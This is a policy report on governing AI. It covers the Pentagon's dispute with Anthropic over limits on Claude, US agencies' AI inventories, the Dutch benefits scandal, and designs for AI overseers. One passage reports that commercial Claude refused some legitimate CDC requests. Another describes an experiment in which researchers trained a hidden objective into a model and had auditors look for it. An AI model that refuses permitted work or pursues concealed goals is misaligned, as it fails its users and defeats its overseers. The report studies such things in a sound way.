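Both sides could be right about different weapons. Suppose a new system would save *s* lives a month, testing it would take *t* months, and there is a probability *p* that it has a hidden fault that would kill *h* people. If the test would find the fault, testing first saves lives when *p × h* is greater than *s × t*. For a system that would save five lives a month, a six-month test would lead to 30 deaths that the system could have prevented. If the chance of a serious fault is 10%, the test is worthwhile only if the fault would kill more than 300 people. In peacetime *s* is close to zero, so the delay would lead to almost no such deaths, although it may hold back a weapon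 that would deter an attack.

Hegseth told officials to make wartime trade-offs whether or not the country was at war. The United States had troops fighting in spring 2026, which strengthens his case for hurrying equipment they needed but is a poor reason to hurry a weapon for a possible war years later. AI may also make *h* larger, because a faulty software update, unlike a bad batch of rifles, can reach every unit at once.

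Better testing methods could ease the conflict. In a December 2025 report, GAO recommended involving testers early and testing repeatedly during development. The Pentagon's policy for buying software already included some of these practices, but its policies for major weapons and fast-track programmes mostly did not. Early testing would find faults while they were still cheap to fix, but it would require more testers at the start of each programme.

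### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic let the military use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence, but its terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

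Those terms provided weak oversight because Anthropic had to trust the Pentagon to follow them. As the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains, Anthropic could not enforce the terms technically and could not directly see how the Pentagon used its models.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its AI model, Claude. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 strategy then ordered similar wording in every AI contract within 180 days. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Pentagon official Emil Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do.

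Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave the company three days to agree. If it did not, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated Claude as a danger and the second treated it as essential.

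Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The Pentagon then formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic had to challenge the designations in separate courts and sued in both on 9 March.

### Two courts

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had not given it a proper chance to respond. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum by Michael, who was also negotiating the contract. Pentagon rules required the intelligence chief to provide the risk assessment.

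Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut off Claude during a military operation. The government later dropped this claim because the company had no access to the model once it was on military systems. It argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with an update. The day after the designation became final, Michael had written to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin thought this message did not fit with a real fear of sabotage.

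The appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled the other way on 25 September, upholding the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon reasonably feared the company "might manipulate Claude’s design to prevent it from performing national-security functions" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

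The majority had some basis for worrying about reliability. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to fix this. A similar refusal in combat could be dangerous. But the Pentagon used a version made for national security work. In the California case the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. So its case against Anthropic in particular rested on distrust of the company.

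The rulings do not directly conflict in their effects because they concern different laws. The Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and keep contractors from using it in military work. Lin's ruling, which remained in force after the Washington decision, blocks Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's attempt to stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic at all.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to the rehearing because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

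### Who should set the limits

Anthropic's warning about autonomous weapons carries weight because the company knows how Claude fails better than military commanders do. But Anthropic is unelected, and Joel Thayer of AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in court, argues that a company embedded in military systems should not keep "a private veto over lawful operations." One supplier's refusal is also a weak safeguard if the Pentagon can buy a similar model from a rival that sets no limits.

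Even Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. The Pentagon could have ended the contract, and Amodei had offered to help it switch to another supplier. The wider penalties matter for oversight because they could discourage other companies from speaking up about their models' weaknesses. Anthropic told the court that losing its military-related customers would cost it several billion dollars in 2026. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic, although their employers could gain from its exclusion.

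The Pentagon answers to an elected president and knows more about war than its suppliers do. Its "any lawful use" rule limits the use of AI only as far as the law does. No American statute bans autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive on them. The law gives Americans more protection from surveillance, but much of that law predates software that could cheaply combine millions of people's records.

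Courts can decide whether the government punished a company unlawfully, but they are poorly equipped to decide how reliable a targeting system has to be, and are often reluctant to try. In April, the Washington court declined to suspend the designation, partly because it did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

Congress could write limits that bind every supplier and every defence secretary. For example, it could require the senior review of autonomous weapons by statute, so that the Barrier Removal Board could not waive it. So far it has mostly asked for information, and has not always insisted on getting it. One of the laws Hegseth used against Anthropic required him to tell congressional committees which milder measures he had considered. He sent six identical notices that left this out, and Congress did not ask for more.

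## AI used by civilian government agencies

The White House's AI rules exempt most military systems but apply to the civilian agencies that collect taxes, pay benefits and back business loans. The agency that uses the AI does much of the checking itself.

### A public list of AI uses

An executive order of December 2020 required federal agencies to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, and Congress made this a legal requirement in 2022. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, collects the inventories and decides what goes in them. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) directs agencies to include AI that they are still developing, that they bought from a contractor, or that they stopped using in the past year. For each entry, agencies report what problem the AI is meant to solve, who built it and whether it involves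 personal data. They can report 20 common office uses, such as summarising a long report, as a group. They can withhold an entry from the public where the law allows, but not to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment.

Agencies reported about 3,600 uses for 2025, nearly 70% more than the year before, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Part of the increase came from better reporting. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, mainly because it began to list research projects. Without NASA, the total would have grown by about 50%. (GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the overall growth at 105% because it starts from a lower count for 2024.)

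Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) finds that nearly 60% of the AI uses with a known status were pilots or still in development.

### Rules for high-impact uses

In April 2025 OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) set stricter rules for "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects, for example, people's rights, their safety or their access to credit, housing or government services. For these uses, an agency must:

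- Test the AI before deployment and monitor it afterward.
- Write an impact assessment and have it reviewed by someone in the agency who did not help develop the system.
- Train the staff who operate the AI and keep it under human oversight.
- Offer the people affected a human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.
- Let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

An agency that had not done this by 3 April 2026 had to stop using the AI. Small pilots are exempt. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. The officer has to report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency has to publish a summary of the reasons.

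Chief AI officers, who decide whether to waive a safeguard, are also responsible for getting their agencies to use more AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) calls them "change agents and AI advocates". Publishing the reasons for a waiver helps, because outsiders can challenge weak reasons.

An agency can avoid the rules without a waiver by deciding that a use is not high-impact. OMB lists kinds of AI that it presumes to be high-impact, but agencies decided that 110 uses of these kinds were not. Many agencies argued that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that this test is "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's rules, thinks it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision at all, since AI often informs a person who then makes the choice.

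Brookings found 32 AI uses that had counted as risky under Biden's rules but lost that status in 2025, including a tool that sorts threats for FBI field offices. In August 2026, the federal personnel office advised that the high-impact rules probably don't cover AI that helps evaluate job applicants either, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). But about 85% of the risky uses that Brookings could trace from one year to the next kept their status, so most agencies did not use the new definition to avoid the rules.

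Compliance is a bigger problem. For more than 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed in 2025, agencies did not provide all the required information about how they were managing the risks. After the April 2026 deadline, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply. Some had met the requirements, while others had reclassified uses or still had work to finish. A few seemed to have missed the deadline entirely.

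### An auditor that cannot give orders

GAO is outside the executive branch, and only Congress can remove its head, who serves a 15-year term. GAO has a legal right to agencies' records and publishes most of its findings, but it cannot make an agency act on them.

In 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed the AI inventories of 23 civilian agencies and told 15 to correct theirs. The audit made 35 recommendations in all, and agencies had carried out only four by July 2025, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

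Two audits published in 2026 each looked more closely at a single agency. GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting* covered the Small Business Administration (SBA), which backs loans to small firms and helps them win government contracts. The auditors compared the agency's records with the law and OMB's guidance, examined an internal list of its AI uses, and interviewed officials. They found that the SBA had published no inventory from 2021 to 2024.

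Officials at the Small Business Administration (SBA) said they had believed the agency had no AI uses to report for the first three years. But in 2021 it had adopted a machine-learning tool to prevent fraud in its pandemic loan programmes, which officials missed because they did not ask about AI outside the technology office. In 2024 the SBA had an internal list of 21 uses and promised on its website to publish an inventory that December. It did not publish one, and nobody could tell the Government Accountability Office why, because the staff responsible had left and there was no record of the main decisions.

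The SBA paused its AI uses in March 2025 to review them. It published its first inventory on 12 March 2026, six weeks late, listing seven projects at an early stage. It agreed to GAO's one recommendation, to write down who is responsible for the inventory, how they should produce it and what they decide.

That is a modest promise. In September the SBA's own inspector general also called for an AI governance board and better classification of high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). A House bill, the *SBA AI Adoption Reporting Act of 2026*, would make GAO's recommendation a legal requirement.

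### The tax service's missing tools

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has used AI for much longer and keeps a more detailed inventory. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) checked the IRS's inventories from 2022 to 2025 for blank fields and inconsistent dates, compared some entries with technical documents, and drew on interviews with the officials who ran the systems. It also looked for AI missing from the inventories.

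The IRS listed 126 active AI uses in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022. Of these, 65 were either too sensitive to publish or exempt as research, so the public could expect to see fewer than half of them. GAO found at least one fault in 62 entries. Over a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit, and nearly a tenth lacked basic information about their status, such as whether they were already in operation.

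The inventory also left out several contractor-supplied AI tools that gather online information to help build criminal cases. Officials in the criminal investigation unit said OMB's earlier instructions had been unclear about commercial products, and that listing the tools might have revealed sensitive information to people outside law enforcement. GAO suggested listing sensitive tools briefly in the main inventory and in more detail in a separate list, which would mostly address the concern about disclosure.

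In an earlier audit, GAO found that the inventory omitted the AI that the company ID.me used to verify taxpayers' identities, including with biometric technology. IRS officials said they had not known that ID.me was using AI. They could easily have missed other uses of AI, since the agency had not searched thousands of contract documents for them.

Staff cuts made these problems harder to fix. One research unit lost 63 people who had worked on AI at least part of the time. The inventory team stopped its quality reviews in early 2025 and began accepting incomplete entries, reasoning that a partial entry was better than none.

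The IRS agreed to all eight of GAO's recommendations, which include checking the quality of inventory entries, telling staff that contracted and law enforcement tools belong in the inventory, searching existing contracts for AI, and measuring what each use achieves. The criminal investigation unit said it would add seven uses to the inventory. The IRS had updated its policy by the time the audit came out, but GAO still wanted it to explain the rules better to staff.

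### What an inventory can and cannot show

OMB's rules on testing and appeals apply only after someone classifies a use as high-impact, which will not happen if the tool is missing from the agency's records. OMB presumes several kinds of law enforcement AI to be high-impact, so the tools missing from the IRS inventory may have been among those that most needed a review.

A good inventory also helps the agency itself. Two IRS units built separate AI systems to find possible audit issues on the same tax form. Officials in one unit said they might have saved time and money if they had known about the other system.

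But even a complete inventory cannot show whether the AI works. On the form, agencies report whether they have tested a high-impact system, but not how often it was wrong. They also don't report how many people each system affects, so a tool for one small office and a program that scores millions of tax returns each count as one use. Comparing agencies' totals can mislead because agencies write their own entries, and one that reports more carefully may seem to use more AI.

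An entry can also go out of date when staff find a new purpose for a system. The IRS built one model to choose tax returns for research audits, and two other units later used it to look for people not complying with tax law. All three uses shared one entry. GAO wanted them listed separately because the risks might differ, but the IRS disagreed because the goals were similar.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

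The Dutch tax administration paid parents childcare benefit in advance and checked later whether they had been entitled to it. From 2013 it used a risk-scoring program to help choose which applications to check. The program learned from past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect, and gave new ones a score from 0 to 1. Officials reviewed those with the highest scores. Until 2018, one factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and people without it tended to get higher scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the reviewers received no explanation of why the program had picked an application.

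Parents who could not prove they had paid their own small share of the childcare bill might have to repay the whole year's benefit. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros. Officials also decided that many parents had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, which disqualified them from a repayment plan they could afford. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

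Several checks failed. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax administration, warned her superiors that it had treated one group of parents unlawfully and should compensate them, but they did not follow her advice. The National Ombudsman recommended compensation for the same group in August 2017, but the government took more than two years to begin paying. The country's highest administrative court accepted the demands for full repayment until October 2019.

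Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for some of the parents, did much to uncover the scandal. The members of parliament Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten pressed ministers for documents, and journalists at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws brought the affair to national attention. They started from the families' cases, and the role of the risk scores became clear only later.

A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the next month. Prime Minister Mark Rutte returned to office after the election. The data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million in 2021 for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data, and €3.7 million in 2022 over a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters. The fines only moved money within the state. Prosecutors decided not to pursue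 a criminal case against the tax administration. Victims can claim at least €30,000 each.

Parliament changed the law in 2020 to let officials take hardship into account. The government opened a public register of its algorithms in 2022, and the data protection authority set up a unit in 2023 to coordinate their supervision. Listing was optional when the register opened, so the register could have the same gaps as the American inventories.

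The algorithm was only partly to blame. It helped decide whom officials investigated, and its use of nationality made that choice discriminatory. But the law, as officials and judges applied it, turned a small mistake into a ruinous debt, and officials ignored warnings and refused affordable repayment plans. The more than 200 families whose cases exposed the scandal had come under suspicion because an anti-fraud team was investigating their childminding agency, not because of the algorithm's scores.

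A fairer program would have sent different families for review, but those who made a mistake would have faced the same debts. An impact assessment like the one OMB requires might have caught the use of nationality. But officials reviewed each application the program picked, so an agency applying the American test might have argued that the score was not the "principal basis" for any decision and skipped the assessment.

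## How the bodies compare, and what that says about design

Many of the bodies that check AI can give warnings but cannot make anyone act on them. Sandra Palmen, the Dutch tax lawyer, was in the same position when she warned her superiors in 2017. The last column of the table shows how a developer or agency can contest a decision. The table leaves out Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects directors but does not itself review models.

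| Body | Who appoints it | Who pays | Access to unreleased models | Power to stop a model | Duty to publish | Route of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety committee | OpenAI's nonprofit | OpenAI | Yes, through OpenAI's staff | Can halt a release | None | None known |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic chose it | Donors | Yes, while Anthropic agrees | None | None in law, but it publishes redacted reports | Anthropic can require redactions |
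| Auditors under the White House Accord | Each company | Each company | Not specified | None | None | None needed |
| UK AI Security Institute | Ministers | Taxpayers | If the developer agrees | None | None | None needed |
| US review under Executive Order 14409 | The president and his appointees | Taxpayers | Up to 30 days, if the developer agrees | None in the order, but officials have used export controls | None | None in the order; limited for export controls |
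| EU AI Office | European Commission | EU budget | Can demand it, but perhaps not during testing | Can request withdrawal and fine a company that refuses | None for evaluations | EU Court of Justice |
| California, under SB 53 | Voters elect the attorney general | Taxpayers | No, only summaries of risk assessments | None, but can seek fines | Yearly summary of incidents | State courts |
| Federal Trade Commission | President and Senate | Taxpayers | Can demand records | Can seek a court order | Publishes its orders | Federal courts |
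| Pentagon testing office | President and Senate | Taxpayers | Test data for weapons it oversees | None, but tests must finish before full production | Annual report to Congress | None needed |
| GAO | President and Senate | Taxpayers | Agencies' records | None | Publishes most findings | Agencies can comment |

No body outside a company has both an undisputed right to examine a commercial model that is still being tested and the power to stop it. METR and the British institute probably know the most about such models but cannot stop them, and the EU's powers may not apply until a model is released.

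The last two columns concern protection against a bad overseer. GAO publishes the most and cannot give orders. Appeals are weakest where officials act through informal requests, as they did with GPT-5.6.

### What an imperfect reviewer is worth

Suppose 2% of frontier releases are dangerous and each would cause $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $20 billion per release. If a reviewer detects 60% of the dangerous models and can stop half of those, it removes 30% of the harm, or $6 billion per release. If it also delays 10% of safe releases at a cost of $1 billion each, the delays cost about $0.1 billion per release. The reviewer is worth about $5.9 billion per release, minus its running costs.

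The net benefit of review per release is *p × d × s × H − (1 − p) × f × C*. Here *p* is the share of releases that are dangerous, *d* is the share of dangerous releases that the reviewer detects, *s* is the share of detected releases that it stops, and *H* is the harm prevented by stopping each one. The reviewer also delays a share *f* of safe releases, at a cost of *C* each.

If the reviewer can neither stop a model nor influence anyone who can, *s* is zero, and so is the benefit, however good the tests are. Tests that detected 80% of dangerous models would raise the benefit from $6 billion to $8 billion. Letting the reviewer stop every dangerous model it detects would raise it to $12 billion.

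The answer changes when danger is rarer or delay costs more:

| Share of releases that are dangerous | Cost of delaying a safe release | Harm avoided per release | Cost of delays per release | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1 billion | $6 billion | $0.1 billion | +$5.9 billion |
| 2% | $20 billion | $6 billion | $2 billion | +$4 billion |
| 0.1% | $1 billion | $0.3 billion | $0.1 billion | +$0.2 billion |
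| 0.1% | $10 billion | $0.3 billion | $1 billion | −$0.7 billion |
| 0.01% | $1 billion | $0.03 billion | $0.1 billion | −$0.07 billion |

If a delay costs $1 billion, the reviewer breaks even when about one release in 3,000 is dangerous. Much of the disagreement about oversight is about *p*. Two people who put the risk of a trillion-dollar disaster at one in 50 and one in 10,000 can agree on everything else and still want different laws.

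False assurance can cancel the benefit of review. If developers take less care because they expect the reviewer to catch their mistakes, the share of dangerous releases might rise from 2% to 3%. Expected harm would then be $30 billion before review and $21 billion after it, which is more than the $20 billion expected with no reviewer.

All these figures are invented, and nobody knows the real value of *d* for any AI overseer. Researchers can estimate it by planting faults. In an Anthropic experiment in 2025, researchers trained a hidden objective into a model and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the one that failed was the only team without access to the model's weights and training data. One experiment with four teams is weak evidence, but it suggests that deeper access improves detection. A regulator could run the same kind of test on auditors before approving them.

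### Separating the promoter from the regulator

A separate agency avoids the conflict that damaged the Atomic Energy Commission, but it costs more and has to find its own experts. Poland's digital ministry wanted a fully independent AI authority. According to the European think tank interface, the finance ministry objected to the cost. Under the resulting compromise, the authority relies on the digital ministry for operational support.

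In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) argues that formal independence is no longer a reason to prefer one US agency over another, because since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* the president can remove the leaders of independent agencies at will. He proposes turning the part of the Commerce Department's testing centre that evaluates models into a supervisor, which would oversee an industry body like FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator.

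The industry body's private board would then provide the independence, because the president could not dismiss its members. They would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. A new independent governor would need a majority in each group, so neither group could easily pack the board.

A private body with binding rules cannot be very independent of its supervisor. The Constitution requires a public agency to approve the rules, and some courts have indicated that the agency must also be able to edit them. In finance, Congress gave the SEC more authority over the industry's regulators in 1975, and the SEC also used informal pressure to shape their conduct (Cato Institute, 2026). A president who controlled an AI supervisor could pressure a private AI body in the same way. Thomas would confine the supervisor's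 edits to listed subjects, require reasons for them and let courts settle disputes. Those limits would slow political interference but probably not prevent it.

### Where the money comes from

A legislature that funds an overseer year by year can leave it with too little money to do its job. The US AI Safety Institute began with only $10 million, according to Wallsten.

Fees are a steadier source of funding. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants the government to license frontier developers, recommends the model of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which charges companies to review their drugs. But companies that pay expect something in return. The FDA's fees came with deadlines for its decisions, and every five years it negotiates new terms with the industry before Congress renews the law. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved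 just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, though FDA economists disputed the data.

*New Digital Regulator Summit 2026* (2026), a research agenda for a proposed technology regulator, also lists the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau as a model to study. The bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve rather than through a yearly vote in Congress, but such funding offers little protection if the president can replace the agency's director. In February 2025, Trump's acting director told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter, and Congress later cut the limit on its funding by almost half.

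Thomas proposes a levy on companies that supply computing power, who would pass the cost on to their customers. No developer could threaten to withhold its share, and the levy would also cover foreign models run on American computers. The law would set a minimum and a maximum rate. At 0.1%, the levy would raise $100 million from every $100 billion of computing.

Wallsten prefers an irrevocable endowment for a research institute with about 14 scholars and a budget of $12 million a year. At a withdrawal rate of 4%, the endowment would have to be about $300 million. Donors could not threaten to stop paying, but no one could cut off the institute's funding if it did poor work. An endowment suits research better than inspection, because the cost of inspection rises with the number of models. The institute would also need to be a separate legal entity, so that a host university could not close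 it. Oxford University closed its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024, although by Wallsten's account the institute had not lost its funding.

Funding does not guarantee a body access to companies' models. The Council on Foreign Relations article therefore proposes putting funding and access in the same multiyear agreement, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. The access would include models that companies use only internally.

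### Government testers or approved private ones

Government testers can use classified intelligence, which OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* counts among the resources no private company can replicate. A law can also give them a right of entry. Private testers can pay more and hire faster, but the companies they examine usually choose them.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much that matters. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit. In a study published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues changed the rules for a random selection of factories. They assigned each one an auditor at random, paid the auditor a fixed fee from a common fund, and sent someone else to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors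 more for accuracy. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories polluted less. The study could not separate the effects of these changes.

AI regulators could copy the random assignment and the common fund. The repeat measurements would be harder to copy, because two competent teams have more room to disagree about whether a model is deceptive than about how much smoke a chimney emits. Random assignment also needs a pool of auditors, and few organisations can test a frontier model. The Council on Foreign Relations article suggests expanding the pool by pairing organisations such as RAND, which has done classified research for decades, with groups that know civil rights law.

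A mixed system could use government testers for weapons and hacking, where intelligence helps most, and private auditors to check whether a company follows its own procedures. The law would have to name one official who must act on the results, because otherwise each group could leave the decision to the other.

### Secret results or public ones

The same article recommends three levels of disclosure: a public rating for each model, detailed findings for the company, and classified details of dangerous abilities. A small group with security clearances would tell evaluators about current threats, but the government would not write the tests. The article calls for these rules to be in place before the first dangerous finding, because secrecy tends to spread when nobody has set limits on it.

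*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) uses the term "meta-transparency" for embedded evaluators' right to disclose the limits on their work. This right lets readers discount a conclusion that rests on missing evidence, but they still cannot check it. A law could also require the full report to be sent to a second body, such as a congressional committee, with the power to decide whether each redaction was necessary.

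### Rules and discretion

The law professor Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that precise rules take more work to write than vague standards but less to apply, so they are worth writing for situations that come up often. Frontier releases are few and differ a great deal, so his argument favours letting officials judge each one. But wide discretion lets officials favour a friendly company and leaves developers unsure what officials will require.

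Thomas combines the two. His industry body would cover any company with a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, a threshold companies can check for themselves. The supervisor would update the threshold, since existing members would have an interest in setting it to their own advantage. The supervisor could also designate a company that had plainly arranged its business to avoid the rules.

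An industry that writes its own rules may write only the minimum. American electricity regulators can order the industry's standards body to propose a standard on a particular matter, but Thomas notes that they cannot impose consequences if the response is inadequate. He would let the AI supervisor set a deadline and then write the rule itself if the industry's version fell short. This would work only if the supervisor had enough expertise to make the threat believable.

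Rules about procedures also stay useful longer than rules about test scores, so the Council on Foreign Relations article advises certifying a company's processes and continuous monitoring. But procedures didn't stop Boeing from releasing an unsafe plane, and an AI company could likewise follow an approved procedure carefully and still release something dangerous.

### Hiring people who could earn more elsewhere

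Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year. Congress does not let civil servants earn that much, which is one of his main reasons for wanting a private body. At $1 million each, the 160 staff that one study recommended for EU supervision of general-purpose models would cost $160 million a year. The British institute has hired well at lower salaries, so some experts will accept less pay for interesting work and early access to models.

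Companies could lend engineers to the committees that draft rules, while permanent staff enforced them. Thomas would also license the company safety officers who sign off on tests. An officer who refused to sign would risk losing their job but keep a qualification that other employers recognised.

The Council on Foreign Relations article recommends scholarships in return for public service, and conflict-of-interest rules that stop evaluators from using the job as a route to one at an AI developer. Strict rules would make hiring harder, and the evidence that people go easy on future employers is mixed. A 2015 study of SEC lawyers found that those who later joined law firms had generally pursued their cases more aggressively, perhaps to show off their skill. But an evaluator who hopes to work for the company under review has more reason to be lenient than a lawyer who hopes to join a law firm,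 because the law firm is not the defendant. A waiting period before evaluators can join a company they reviewed is therefore probably worth the lost recruits.

### Emergency orders that expire

Thomas describes the US government's actions against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as improvised and thinks neither the developers nor the government believes the approach is working. A law could allow quick action without leaving it open-ended.

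An official should need stronger evidence for an order that lasts longer. Suppose halting a model for 14 days costs $0.5 billion and a disaster would cost $1 trillion. The halt is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 0.05 percentage points. Permanently blocking the model in the earlier release example would have to lower the chance by more than 2.5 points to be worthwhile.

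An official could halt a model on modest evidence by giving written reasons. The order would lapse after 14 days unless a judge extended it on stronger evidence. American federal courts use the same period for restraining orders that judges issue without hearing the other side. The law would also have to stop officials from issuing a new order every two weeks on the same facts, and give the judge an independent expert. If a developer planned to publish a model's weights, the order would have to come before release.

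### Watching a government that wants AI

A government may want a powerful model for its armed forces, or want its own companies to beat foreign ones. OpenAI reasonably argues that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules for AI, but someone still has to check their decisions. ControlAI recommends against putting an American regulator in the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies, though for the practical reason that legal limits on their dealings with Americans would make it hard for them to work with AI companies.

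The best available check on a regulator is an official who answers to somebody else. Congress could require the regulator to send GAO every decision to clear, delay or block a model, along with the reasons and any classified evidence. GAO could then check whether the regulator treated rival companies alike and held the government's own systems to the same standard. It would find favouritism too late to help a company whose model had been blocked, so that company would need to go to court. GAO's findings also lead to action only if Congress wants to act, and Congress has usually investigated presidents less when their own party controlled it.

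State attorneys general and foreign regulators are also useful because the president does not appoint them. The EU, for example, could open a case against an American company that the US government preferred to leave alone. But these regulators could also pursue local interests, so they work better as a supplement to a national overseer than as a replacement.

### Several overseers at once

If two reviewers each detect 60% of dangerous models and make their mistakes independently, together they will detect 84%. But if each also wrongly flags 10% of safe models, together they will wrongly flag 19%. The net benefit depends on whether either reviewer can act alone. The table shows the net benefit per release, again assuming that half the dangerous models they agree to act on are stopped in time.

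| | 2% dangerous, $1 billion per delay | 0.1% dangerous, $10 billion per delay |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | +$5.9 billion | −$0.7 billion |
| Two, and either can act | +$8.2 billion | −$1.5 billion |
| Two, and both must agree | +$3.6 billion | +$0.1 billion |

A second overseer with its own veto is valuable if disasters are fairly likely and delays do little harm. If disasters are rare and delays do a lot of harm, it is better to require both overseers to agree to a halt. A sensible law might let either body impose a short halt but require both to agree to a longer one.

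Real reviewers are not independent, because they use the same published tests, hire from the same small group of people and often see the same documents from the developer. If two reviewers make identical mistakes, the second adds nothing. A second reviewer would help more if it used a different method. For example, one could test the model while the other interviews staff and reads incident records.

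Overlap can also make it unclear who is responsible. Each body may assume that another has dealt with a warning, and after an accident each can blame the rest. A developer may also have to file different reports on the same incident in California, New York and Brussels, on different deadlines. A shared reporting form would reduce that burden and give every overseer the same facts. The law would still need to specify which body must decide how to respond.

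### Beyond national borders

A national overseer cannot inspect developers abroad, even though their models could harm people anywhere. Thomas proposes forbidding American cloud companies from offering a foreign model until the industry body has certified it. He concedes that a determined individual could still get around this restriction. Developers may also choose to work in another country to avoid strict rules.

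Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, sort the proposals for international bodies by what the body would do:

- Establish the scientific facts, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does.
- Help governments agree on norms, as the G7 and OECD do.
- Coordinate national rules, as the international aviation organisation does.
- Enforce limits, with inspections like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency.
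- Respond to emergencies.
- Run joint research, like the physics laboratory CERN.
- Share the benefits of AI, as the vaccine alliance Gavi does with vaccines.

The United Nations set up a scientific panel modelled on the IPCC in August 2025. Maas and Villalobos report the objection that the IPCC came after almost two decades of international climate assessments, and that researchers who study digital technology often cannot get the data they need. Such a panel could help governments agree on the size of the risk, but it could not stop a model. More ambitious proposals call for joint research. Wallsten cites a count of fourteen proposals for a "CERN for AI", the most detailed of which has a budget of €35 billion and 3,000 staff. Such a laboratory might build AI carefully, but it would not by itself restrain companies or countries outside it.

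Enforcement would do most to fill the gap, and it is the hardest to agree on. Inspectors might be able to monitor chips and large training runs, but Wallsten describes the methods as proposals that nobody has yet validated. Governments also disagree about what they want. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Britain refused to sign the declaration because it thought the text did too little on governance and security, while the United States thought the text went too far towards regulation.

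Google has proposed a looser system, in which each country tests its own companies' models and accepts the others' approvals. This would avoid sending foreign inspectors into American or Chinese laboratories. But a government eager to help its companies could approve their models too easily. A 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues addresses this by having an international body certify each country's regulatory system, much as aviation authorities audit one another's safety oversight. Countries would refuse AI products from any country that failed certification.
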